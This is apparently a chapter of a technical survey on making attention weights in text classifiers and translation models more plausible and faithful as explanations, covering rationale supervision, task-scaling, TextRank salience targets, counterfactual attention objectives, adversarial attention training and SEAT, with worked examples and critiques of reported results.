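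The number of BiLSTM layers mattered more than the choice of penalty. With three or five layers instead of one, attention became less plausible under all three methods, even as classification improved. Much like Tutek and Šnajder, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that deeper encoders keep the features needed for the label and suppress those that distinguish one word from another. They conclude that plausible attention in deep transformers remains doubtful. The later hate speech results show that a transformer can produce plausible attention when supervision targets one head, but not that the head explains the decision.

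Nguyen and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so their experiments cannot settle which rationales improve it. To improve faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues recommend marking the smallest set of words that determines the label. Kamp and colleagues found evidence that broader rationales are better for accuracy. On HateXplain, three of the four models gained more from words that any annotator had marked than from words that all of them had marked, and the fourth gained about the same from both. Developers may therefore have to choose between accuracy and faithfulness when selecting rationales.

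The architecture can also prevent some of the copying. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Marshall and Wallace, 2016) encodes each sentence of a document separately, estimates the probability that an annotator would mark it, and uses these probabilities to weight the sum of the sentence vectors. No sentence vector can contain evidence from another sentence, so whatever a highlighted sentence contributes to the prediction comes from text the reader can see. The paper also argues that the highest-rated sentences are, by construction, the ones the model relied on most. This is slightly too strong, because a sentence with a large weight can have a vector that barely affects the output.

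### What people made of the explanations

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, used this model to test whether people prefer supervised explanations. They trained it on 1,800 film reviews with marked sentences and compared it with a version that learned its attention from the document labels alone. Supervision raised accuracy from 88.5 to 90.0 per cent.

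Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two copies of a review and its predicted label. One copy highlighted the three sentences that the supervised model weighted most, and the other highlighted the unsupervised model's top three. The workers judged which copy's highlights better supported the label. On the 166 test reviews that both models had classified correctly, they preferred the supervised model 43.5 per cent of the time and the unsupervised model 20.5 per cent, and rated the two as equal 36.1 per cent of the time. They also preferred the unsupervised model's sentences to randomly chosen ones, by 57.2 to 15.7 per cent. In the examples that Strout and colleagues print, unsupervised attention tended to highlight sentences about the plot, while supervised attention more often highlighted the reviewer's opinions.

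The experiment measures how well the highlighted sentences justify a right answer, which is a form of plausibility, because the workers knew the label and saw only correct predictions. They also did not have to use the explanations for any task, such as predicting the model's output, catching its errors or classifying reviews more accurately.

Among the reviews that both models misclassified, Strout and colleagues noticed that the supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label. The unsupervised model more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct label, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake. They had too few cases to draw a conclusion, and they ask whether an explanation should offer the best support for a decision or give people a reason to question it.

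## Adding word importance scores to attention

Human rationales are expensive to collect, and a model can learn to match them without relying on the marked words. Chrysostomou and Aletras proposed two methods in 2021 that use word importance scores from other sources. Task-scaling learns a score for each word in the vocabulary and multiplies the attention weights by it. *Enjoy the Salience* takes its scores from a keyword extractor before training, then trains the attention weights to be closer to them. Like tying, both methods start from the idea that an attention weight describes a word in context and not the word alone.

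### One score per word

An ordinary classifier passes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t$ to its output layer. Task-scaling replaces it with

$$\mathbf{c} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, s_t\, \mathbf{h}_t,$$

where $s_t$ depends only on which word stands at position $t$. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried three ways of computing it from the word's embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:} \quad & s_t = \sum_{j} u_t\, x_{tj} \\
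\text{feature-wise:} \quad & s_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{x}_t \\
\text{convolutional:} \quad & s_t = \sum_{k} f_k(u_t\, \mathbf{x}_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The linear version multiplies each word's whole embedding by one learned number $u_t$, then sums over the embedding's components $j$. The feature-wise version learns a separate number for every component. The convolutional version passes the linear version's scaled embedding through 15 filters $f_k$, each applied to one word at a time, and adds up the results.

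Because the embeddings stay frozen, the linear and feature-wise versions can express almost exactly the same scores, with any number possible for any word. They differ mainly in size. For the 13,686-word vocabulary of the sentiment sentences, the linear version adds 13,686 parameters and the feature-wise version adds 4.1 million. The two performed about equally well.

The scores can be negative and have no upper limit, so the products $\alpha_t s_t$ are no longer attention weights in the usual sense. For a two-way linear output, the logit becomes $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t z_t$. Here is how that could work out for the text *was a waste*, with logits for the negative class:

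| | *was* | *a* | *waste* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Word score $s_t$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Scaled weight $\alpha_t s_t$ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Per-position logit $z_t$ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Contribution $\alpha_t s_t z_t$ | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

Attention alone ranks *was* first, while the scaled weights rank *waste* first by a wide margin. Scaling also makes the output depend on attention, even though the hidden states are nearly interchangeable. Swapping the first and third attention weights changes the probability from 0.817 to 0.905 with the scores, but only from 0.882 to 0.884 without them.

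A heatmap of the attention weights would still show *was* as the darkest word, because the weights do not include the scores. Multiplying each weight by its gradient includes them. The derivative of the logit with respect to $\alpha_t$ is $s_t z_t$, so weight times gradient equals the contribution in the last row. Task-scaling should therefore improve the ranking by weight times gradient much more than the ranking by raw attention.

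### What remains contextual

The score is the only one of the three factors in a contribution that does not depend on context. If the BiLSTM has copied evidence from the critic Marsh's signature into the state at *waste*, the contribution of *waste* includes that evidence, multiplied by a large score.

Training does not guarantee that neutral words get low scores either. With the usual logistic loss, the derivative with respect to a score is $(\hat{y} - y)\,\alpha_t z_t$, where $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. Without context, *was* has the same logit in every review, so positive and negative reviews move its score in opposite directions. But if the encoder copies the review's sentiment into the state at *was*, the logit is positive in positive reviews and negative in negative ones, so both raise the score.

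In his doctoral thesis, *Model Interpretability for Natural Language Processing Applications*, Chrysostomou (2022) examines the scores that the linear version learned. On IMDB, the most extreme scores belong to sentiment words such as *excellent*, *perfect* and *waste*. However, the signs of the scores do not match the classes. On the drug-reaction tweets, for example, *withdrawal* has a negative score and *sick* a positive one. He attributes this to complex relationships between words and classes. A simpler reason to expect it is that the output depends on the product $s_t z_t$, so the encoder can reverse the sign of the logit to suit the sign of the score. A reader can take a score's size as a hint of importance, but cannot tell from its sign which class the word supports.

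### Deleting words from five kinds of encoder

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested task-scaling on the sentiment sentences, IMDB, the drug-reaction tweets, business and world news, and the anaemia notes. They tried five encoders on each dataset, each with additive and dot-product attention, for a total of 50 combinations. They added a separate attention layer on top of BERT to make its results comparable with those of the other encoders.

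They ran the erasure test on input words instead of hidden states. They measured how often removing the top-ranked word flipped the decision, and what share of the words they had to remove before it flipped. This table gives that share for the ordinary model and then for the linear version, averaged over datasets and attention functions. A lower share is better.

| Encoder | Ranked by attention weight | Ranked by weight × gradient |
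|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 / 0.46 | 0.52 / 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GRU | 0.57 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.27 / 0.16 |
| No context | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.15 |

The combined ranking improved with every encoder, especially those that mix words the most. On the anaemia notes, which average 2,180 words, it needed about 44 deletions instead of 220. Raw attention improved much less, and not at all with the convolutional and context-free encoders.

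On the single-word test, raw attention did worse in scaled models than in ordinary ones. Deleting its top word flipped 7.3 per cent of decisions, down from 8.4 per cent, with additive attention, and 4.3 per cent, down from 5.4 per cent, with dot-product attention. The combined ranking did better in scaled models. Deleting its top word flipped 14.0 per cent of decisions, up from 11.7 per cent, with additive attention, and 11.8 per cent, up from 8.2 per cent, with dot-product attention. The algebra predicts this pattern, since the scores do part of the weighting and the raw attention weights leave them out.

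Chrysostomou's thesis gives revised figures for the same experiments, with even smaller gains for raw attention. The share of words fell from 0.52 to 0.48 with additive attention, compared with 0.44 to 0.39 in the paper, and only from 0.60 to 0.58 with dot-product attention. The combined ranking kept its gains, with the share falling from 0.32 to 0.20 for additive attention and from 0.37 to 0.22 for dot-product attention.

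Accuracy mostly held up, though BERT was a partial exception. On the sentiment sentences with dot-product attention, BERT's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.89 with the linear version and to 0.85 with the feature-wise version. The convolutional version kept F1 at 0.91 but did not help BERT in the deletion test, where the combined ranking went from 0.52 to 0.57.

The context-free network is again an alternative that takes less computation. Without scaling, its combined ranking needed 17% of the words, about the same as a scaled GRU. Its F1 on IMDB was 0.88, equal to the scaled GRU's, but it scored two or three points lower on the sentiment sentences.

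### Comparison with saliency methods

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the combined ranking in scaled models with three saliency methods in ordinary models: deleting one word at a time, gradient × input, and integrated gradients. The combined ranking needed fewer deletions in 40 of the 50 combinations. They conclude that task-scaling provides more faithful explanations than these methods.

That comparison changes the model and the explanation method at once. The saliency methods also improve when applied to the scaled models, as the paper's appendix shows. Averaged over all 50 combinations, gradient × input needed 40 per cent of the words in ordinary models and 23 per cent in scaled ones, compared with 20 per cent for the combined ranking. The thesis figures give nearly the same averages. So most of the advantage over gradient × input comes from the changed model. Within the scaled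 models, the combined ranking still matched or beat all three saliency methods in 45 of the 50 combinations, which is a respectable result for a method that takes so little compute.

Every ranking might flip decisions sooner for two reasons. The scaled model may depend on fewer words, as Chrysostomou and Aletras intended, so any decent method finds them. Its decisions may also be easier to flip whichever words are deleted. An ordinary model always gives its output layer a weighted average of hidden states, however few words remain, while a scaled model gives it a sum that shrinks when the remaining words have low scores. Suppose the states at *was* and *a* keep their logits of 2.0 and 1.9 after *waste* is deleted. The ordinary model's logit would be 1.97, while the scaled model's would fall from 1.50 to 0.34, close to the point where any small bias in the output layer would determine the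 decision. Deleting words in random order in the scaled models would help to separate the two reasons, but the paper does not report this test.

The thesis also measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness, with higher scores better on both. It normalises them by how the model behaves on a blank input, which partly corrects for models that lose confidence easily. Task-scaling improved the combined ranking on these measures too. With BERT, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across the ordinary and scaled models, and sufficiency from 0.66 to 0.74. Chrysostomou takes the agreement between the measures to mean that any one of them would be enough, although they all work by removing words and could share the same faults.

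### A target from a keyword extractor

*Enjoy the Salience* leaves the architecture alone and adds an auxiliary objective. It is built like the loss for human rationales, but the target comes from TextRank, an unsupervised algorithm that scores words by their position in a network of neighbours. Each distinct wordpiece (a word or part of one) in a text becomes a node, and wordpieces that occur within a window of four words of each other get a link. The algorithm then repeats

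$$\sigma_i = (1 - d) + d \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\sigma_j}{|N(j)|}$$

until the scores settle, where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$ and $d = 0.85$. A wordpiece scores highly if it has many neighbours, especially neighbours with few other links.

This formula doesn't take the task or the meaning of words into account. In the text *the plot is dull and the cast is dull*, if only adjacent words count as neighbours for simplicity, *the* and *is* each score 1.26, while the other four words, including *dull*, score 0.86 to 0.88. The paper mentions no step that filters out such function words.

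After normalising the scores to sum to one, Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tune the model with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the last layer's attention from the special token at the start of the text, averaged over heads. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one Zhong and colleagues used for human rationales. It mainly penalises attention to words with low salience, with a smaller penalty for low attention to salient words.

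The penalty pulls attention only very weakly toward TextRank. The chosen values of $\lambda$ were 0.001 and 0.0001, compared with 0.3 in Zhong's experiments. For a 363-word medical abstract with a nearly even target, the penalty could add at most about 0.0006 to the loss. It may still matter late in fine-tuning, when the task loss on the training texts is close to zero, but the paper does not report how closely the final attention weights followed TextRank.

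### Faster flips in BERT

The tests used BERT and two variants, SciBERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets, including AG News (news in four topics), Evidence Inference (whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised or lowered an outcome) and SemEval (the sentiment of tweets). F1 stayed within a point of the ordinary model's, except on Evidence Inference, where it fell from 0.82 to 0.80.

Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention, attention × gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. With the TextRank target, decisions flipped after fewer deletions in 19 of the 20 comparisons. They tried two other targets: TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection, and the chi-squared statistic, which normally measures how strongly a word is associated with a class. The thesis adds results on the same models for task-scaling and for both methods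 together. The table gives the share of words deleted before the decision flips when words are ranked by attention alone.

| Dataset | Ordinary | TextRank | TF-IDF | Chi-squared | Task-scaling | TextRank and task-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| AG News | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
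| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| SemEval tweets | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

TextRank brings large gains on MultiRC, where ordinary attention barely beat a random order (0.44). It fails only on news topics, which is odd because keywords ought to be most useful there.

### How a target that ignores the task could help

TextRank scores are computed before training starts, so they can shape the model's reasoning but cannot describe it. If the last layer has to collect its information from certain positions, the lower layers can learn to put useful evidence there, and the attention weights then point to states that affect the decision. If this explanation is right, the target need not contain any information about the task. The results in the table are consistent with this, since the chi-squared target, which should contain the most information about the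 labels, generally did worse than TextRank. *Enjoy the Salience* instead attributes TextRank's advantage over TF-IDF to scoring words within each text rather than across the collection.

An arrangement of this kind would make attention faithful to the hidden states, but not necessarily to the words.

Two features of the experiment could also have improved the scores. Chrysostomou and Aletras used the deletion measure itself, on separate development data, to choose $\lambda$ from three values, and the ordinary model had no comparable setting to tune. As with task-scaling, the rankings that do not use attention also improved. On MultiRC, gradient × input went from 0.40 to 0.30. The models may have come to rely on fewer words, or their predictions may flip more easily no matter which words one deletes.

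In their analysis of word types, Chrysostomou and Aletras report in the main text that the method shifted importance towards adjectives and adverbs on the sentiment sentences, but their appendix ranks proper nouns, auxiliary verbs, pronouns and interjections highest. On AG News, the models gave a great deal of importance to proper nouns, which is sensible, but also to unidentified symbols, which Chrysostomou and Aletras count as a limitation.

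### Training a new classifier on the selected words

The paper measures sufficiency indirectly, using FRESH, a procedure by Jain and colleagues that extracts the top-ranked words and trains a second classifier on those alone. The extracts covered 20 per cent of each text, or 10 per cent for Evidence Inference. As a control, one set of models had a uniform target, which gave every word the same salience. These are the second classifier's F1 scores when attention selected the words.

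| Dataset | Ordinary | TextRank target | Uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| AG News | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| MultiRC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SemEval tweets | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

TextRank helped on the two sentiment datasets. On AG News and MultiRC, all three models scored within a point of the full-text score, so scores on these datasets don't distinguish good extracts from poor ones. When the extract had to be one unbroken span, the gains on the sentiment datasets shrank to one point, and the MultiRC score fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

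The uniform target is a weaker control than it looks. It flattens the attention weights, so the top 20 per cent becomes partly arbitrary, and that alone would probably make the extracts worse. The paper gives no deletion results for the uniform target, which could have shown whether any fixed target makes decisions flip sooner.

*Enjoy the Salience* treats a better second classifier as a sign of more faithful rationales. But the second classifier, like the layperson in Treviso and Martins's test, can succeed by using words that the original model did not rely on. Elsewhere in the thesis, Chrysostomou more carefully calls such scores a measure of how informative the rationales are.

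### Using both methods together

In the thesis, the gains from the two methods mostly cancelled out, even though the methods act on different parts of the model. Together they usually did worse than either alone, and on AG News and MultiRC attention did worse than in the ordinary model.

A model could in principle satisfy the penalty by making its attention follow TextRank and using the scores to do the actual weighting. If so, attention × gradient should have stayed good, since it includes the scores. But on MultiRC it worsened from 0.38 in the ordinary model to 0.51 with both methods, although each method alone had improved it to about 0.25.

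Chrysostomou recommends task-scaling as the more stable choice because it needs no prior target or tuning, but recommends the salience loss when a developer cannot add parameters. Neither the papers nor this part of the thesis compares these methods with tying or the conicity penalty.

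## Training attention to pass counterfactual and perturbation tests

A developer can also turn a test of attention into a training loss, so that the model learns to pass the test. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar trained translation models to change their output when someone alters the attention weights. Two other groups trained text classifiers to do nearly the opposite, keeping their output the same when the change to attention is small.

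### Counterfactual attention in translation

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) trained a recurrent German-English translation model. For one output word at a time, they kept the preceding translation fixed, altered the attention weights, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. In one sentence, the model translated *verfügbar* as *accessible* while attending mostly to *verfügbar*. It still produced *accessible* when *verfügbar* received no attention and *alle* ("all") received the most.

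They tried three alterations. The table shows how often the output word survived them, in per cent.

| Alteration | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled, with a new top position | 33 | 6 |
| Equal weights | 53 | 11 |
| Top position removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the three | 68 | 21 |

Function words, such as *the* and *of*, made up 68 per cent of the output, so about 53 per cent of all words stayed the same under at least one alteration. This is a lower bound, because a wider search might find suitable weights for other words.

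The decoder could predict many of the surviving words from the English it had already produced. Among content words, *bit* survived 88 per cent of the time and *course* 87 per cent, probably because they often complete "a little bit" and "of course". The end-of-sentence marker survived 94 per cent of the time. But the decoder still needed some information from the source. When Moradi and colleagues set every attention weight to zero, no content words survived, and commas were the only function words that did.

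### Rewarding a change in the output

In *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) turned the same three alterations into a measure of faithfulness:

$$F(M) = \frac{\text{output words that change under the tests}}{\text{all output words}}.$$

When the measure includes all three tests, a word has to change under each one. The shuffling test is lenient because it reshuffles several times and requires only one change.

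A count of changed words has no useful gradient, so the training loss uses probabilities instead. Let $y$ be the correct word, $\hat{y}$ the word the model chooses with its own attention weights $\alpha$, and $\alpha^{(k)}$ the weights after alteration $k$. For each word the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_k \lambda_k \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha^{(k)}).$$

The second term falls as the model's own prediction becomes less probable under altered attention. The main version sets $\lambda$ to 1. It sets $\lambda_k$ to 0.5 for removing the top position, 0.375 for making the weights equal and 0.125 for shuffling.

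If the model's choice is correct and there is only one alteration, this loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct word's probability under altered attention to its probability under normal attention. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 normally and 0.4 under altered attention has a loss of −0.69. A model that gives it 0.04 and 0.02 has the same loss, although it translates far worse.

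That may be why the first attempts trained poorly. Moradi and colleagues solved the problem by starting from a model they had already trained in the ordinary way. They also capped the second term at 2.5 per word, which removes the reward for pushing a probability below about 0.08. With the cap, the loss of the worse model in the example rises to 0.72.

They tested two language pairs from the IWSLT collections. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary model's result first and the retrained model's second. The faithfulness scores include all three tests.

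| Language pair | Content words (%) | Function words (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78 / 89 | 33 / 82 | 19.68 / 20.40 |
| German to English | 76 / 89 | 32 / 86 | 24.85 / 25.21 |

The faithfulness scores come from the most faithful version of each model whose validation BLEU was within 0.5 of the best. The BLEU scores come from a separate comparison, with three training runs per model, in which the ordinary model received the same amount of extra training. The gains are small but statistically significant.

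One of their examples suggests why the retrained model translates better. The ordinary model translated *es ist alles hier* ("it is all here") as "it's all right". Altering its attention did not change the output, so it had apparently completed a familiar English phrase. The retrained model wrote "it's all here".

The large gains on function words came from changing how the model translates. If an ordinary decoder produces *of* based on the preceding English words, a heatmap over the German words is the wrong explanation, whatever the attention weights are. Retraining makes the decoder depend on the German sentence for such words too. Moradi and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't want this change can leave function words out of the training objective.

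### Transfer between the translation tests

Moradi and colleagues also trained models against one alteration at a time and tested each model on all three. These are the percentages of function words that changed in the Czech-English models.

| Alteration used in training | Top position removed | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 48 | 64 |
| Top position removed | 84 | 87 | 95 |
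| Equal weights | 56 | 98 | 91 |
| Shuffled weights | 74 | 97 | 98 |

Every model improved on function words in the two tests it had not trained on, but training with equal weights transferred poorly for content words. When the top position was removed, the share of content words that changed went from 83 to 84 per cent in Czech and stayed at 81 per cent in German. Under shuffling, the German share fell from 93 to 91 per cent.

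However, the three tests are closely related, and all concern hidden states rather than source words. Moradi and colleagues did not delete source words or compare attention with gradients. They also deliberately avoided comparing attention with human word alignments, following Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

They compared their objective with a penalty on the entropy of attention. In the Czech-English model, the penalty cut the normalised entropy from 0.23 to 0.11, but the share of content words passing all three tests fell from 78 to 73 per cent, and the share of function words stayed at 33 per cent. The faithfulness objective raised the entropy slightly, to 0.27. Concentrating the weights on fewer positions evidently did not make the decoder rely on them more.

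### Training against small worst-case changes

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, started from Jain and Wallace's finding that attention is vulnerable to perturbation and responded with adversarial training. This technique, which comes from image recognition, trains a model on inputs that someone has altered slightly in the most damaging direction. Kitada and Iyatomi alter the attention scores $\mathbf{e}$, before the softmax, by a vector of length $\epsilon$:

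$$\mathbf{r} = \epsilon\,\frac{\mathbf{g}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}, \quad \mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{r}).$$

Both terms are the ordinary task loss, and $\lambda$ is 1. The model therefore has to predict the right label even when its attention shifts in the worst direction.

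Take the three-word text with attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and uneven logits (3.0, −0.2, 0.0), and suppose the correct label is positive. With $\epsilon = 1$, the perturbation moves the weights to (0.40, 0.44, 0.16), and the probability of the positive label falls from 0.887 to 0.752. The model can resist this in two ways. It can raise the first word's score far above the others. With scores of (5, 0, 0), a perturbation of the same size lowers the probability only from 0.951 to 0.946. The encoder can also make the logits similar. With logits of (2.0, 1.9, 2.1) and the original weights, the probability falls only from 0.880 to 0.877.

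The first solution makes attention more decisive, while the second makes it irrelevant. The loss accepts either.

A second version, Attention iAT, builds the perturbation from the differences between scores. For position $t$, it subtracts every other position's score from $e_t$, scales the resulting differences $e_t - e_k$ to a vector of length one, and finds their worst weighted sum. Because of the scaling, the perturbation can be large even when all the scores are close together. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that this pushes the model to separate the scores.

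They used Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM on ten datasets and measured Pearson's correlation between attention and gradients. The loss does not include this correlation, so the method was not trained on this test. The table shows half of the results, and *random noise* there means perturbing the scores in an arbitrary direction.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Random noise | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
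| Sentiment sentences | 0.652 | 0.531 | 0.852 | 0.876 |
| IMDB | 0.788 | 0.628 | 0.819 | 0.861 |
| Hockey and baseball | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.459 | 0.584 | 0.632 | 0.710 |
| SNLI | 0.764 | 0.569 | 0.792 | 0.818 |

Attention iAT had the highest correlation on all ten datasets. Random noise lowered the correlation on eight of them, so the improvement depends on choosing the worst direction. But random noise provided most of the gain in accuracy. For example, F1 on the sentiment sentences rose from 79.27 to 81.90 with random noise and to 82.20 with Attention iAT.

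The higher correlations are encouraging, but sharper attention could partly explain them. The logit changes with a hidden state at the rate $\alpha_t\boldsymbol{\theta}$, so a state with a large weight tends to have a large gradient too. Pearson's correlation also rises when the weights and gradients agree on a single dominant word. Kitada and Iyatomi show plots in which Attention AT concentrates on a few words, but they did not shuffle the weights or delete words in their main evaluations. They also varied $\epsilon$ during training and found that accuracy hardly changed, which shows that the method needs little tuning.

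In a follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) extended both versions to compute perturbations from unlabelled text.

### Stable and explainable attention

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, objected that adversarial training does not keep the new attention close to the original. They replace the ordinary weights $\alpha$ with new ones, $\tilde\alpha$, and keep the rest of the classifier's design. With $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ for the prediction from weights $\alpha$, the new weights count as stable and explainable attention (SEAT) if, for every input,

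$$\begin{aligned}
\text{closeness:} \quad & D_1\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \gamma \\
\text{overlap:} \quad & V_k(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \ge \beta \\
\text{stability:} \quad & D_2\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\tilde\alpha + \boldsymbol\delta)\big) \le \eta \ \text{ for all } \lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert \le R.
\end{aligned}$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how far apart two predictions are, and $V_k$ is the share of the top $k$ positions that the two sets of weights have in common.

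Hu and colleagues write that the two sets of weights must be identical if $\gamma$ is zero. The flat model is a counterexample, because the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0.55, 0.45) both give it a logit of exactly 1.99. The overlap condition is meant to exclude such substitutes.

The training loss adds up one term for each condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_1\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert \le R} D_2\big(\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha), \hat{y}(\tilde\alpha + \boldsymbol\delta)\big)\Big].$$

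An inner loop of gradient steps searches for the worst $\boldsymbol\delta$. The overlap $V_k$ changes only in jumps, when a position enters or leaves the top $k$, so the loss uses a smoother stand-in. With $S$ and $\tilde{S}$ for the top $k$ positions under the old and new weights,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t \in S}|\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t| + \sum_{t \in \tilde{S}}|\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t|\Big).$$

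For example, if $k$ is 2 and the weights change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the old top positions are the first and second, and the new ones are the first and third. The absolute changes in weight sum to 0.20 over the old top positions and 0.25 over the new ones, so the loss is 0.45/4, or about 0.11.

The experiments used $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 1{,}000$ and $k = 7$. On the sentiment sentences and the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the top seven positions overlapped by 93 per cent. These texts average 19 and 23 words, so two random sets of seven positions would overlap by 30 to 37 per cent.

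The overlap condition keeps the explanation close to the original attention, whose faithfulness was in doubt. If ordinary attention highlights *was* when the evidence came from *waste*, SEAT should also highlight *was*, and do so more consistently.

### SEAT's results and their problems

Hu and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, a BiLSTM and BERT, each with an attention layer on top, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech data. They compared SEAT with ordinary attention, adversarial training on word embeddings, and Kitada and Iyatomi's methods. To test stability, they added slight noise to one word's embedding and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights before and after.

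On the sentiment sentences, the divergence without SEAT was 0.019 for the recurrent network, 0.027 for the BiLSTM and 0.005 for BERT. With SEAT it was below 0.000001 for all three. F1 changed by less than a point, although the researchers used F1 on the test data to decide when to stop training, which inflates every method's score. Even without SEAT, the divergence was small compared with the maximum of 0.69, so this noise hardly changed the original heatmaps.

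They also trained recurrent networks from different random seeds. SEAT's attention varied less between seeds on three of the datasets, judging by their plots.

Other figures in the paper seem inconsistent with the definitions of its measures. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports 19.6 for the ordinary recurrent network on the sentiment sentences. Comprehensiveness is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1 either, but it reaches 6.6. In one example, replacing *film* and *horrible* with *movie* and *terrible* changes the ordinary network's prediction from 99.9 per cent negative to 59.2 per cent positive. The paper's formula gives a distance of 0.59 for this change, but the printed value is 0.23.

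The synonym-replacement tests provide little independent evidence, because the printed results for SEAT and the other trained methods largely repeat those for embedding noise at a larger radius. Only the ordinary model's stability figures clearly differ.

SEAT's loss does not involve deleting words, so SEAT was not trained on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. BERT's scores at least fall within the possible range. On the sentiment sentences, its comprehensiveness rose from 0.003 to 0.497 and its sufficiency score improved from 0.310 to 0.000. On hate speech, comprehensiveness rose from 0.0003 to 0.153. These would be real improvements if they held up, but they need independent replication because of the errors elsewhere.

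The paper also retests adversarial training. Under embedding noise, Attention iAT's weights changed more than ordinary attention's in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while its predictions changed less. One would expect this from a loss that constrains only the prediction. Attention AT's comprehensiveness was higher than ordinary attention's in six combinations and lower in the other six.

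### Sensitivity and stability in one model

One model can satisfy both the translation objective and the stability methods, even though they seem contradictory, because they disturb different parts of the computation. Replacing *horrible* with *terrible* changes the input but not the evidence, so the attention and the prediction should both stay much the same. Removing the attention from *horrible* without changing the input withholds evidence that the model supposedly relied on, so the prediction should change.

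The training losses are less distinct. Hu and colleagues want resistance to changes in seeds, embeddings and words, but these are hard to model directly, so they perturb the attention weights instead. Kitada and Iyatomi perturb the attention scores. Both methods train the output to stay stable when attention changes. The size of the change keeps this compatible with the translation objective.

The three-word text with uneven logits meets both requirements. If the weights can shift by at most 0.05 in total length and must still sum to one, the worst shift lowers the probability from 0.887 to 0.874. Removing the first word's weight reverses the decision, as it did in the erasure test.

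Larger perturbations bring the two aims into conflict. Hu and colleagues describe an unlimited $R$ with $\eta = 0$ as the ideal. A model that met it would give the same prediction whatever its attention weights were, which is the fault that Jain and Wallace reported. Even a small $R$ slightly favours flat logits, since the same shift lowers the flat model's probability by less than 0.001.

Neither group tested its models for the property the other group studied. Moradi and colleagues say they did not study robustness to disturbed inputs, and Hu and colleagues did not shuffle SEAT's weights or remove the largest ones.

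### Work from 2025 and 2026

In 2024, Hu and several co-authors extended the definition to image models in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*. Their method perturbs the input itself, adding random noise to the image and removing it with a diffusion model before computing attention. Two of the paper's theorems give conditions under which attention meets the definition and the predicted class stays the same for all nearby images. A reproduction study, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), restates both theorems as conjectures.

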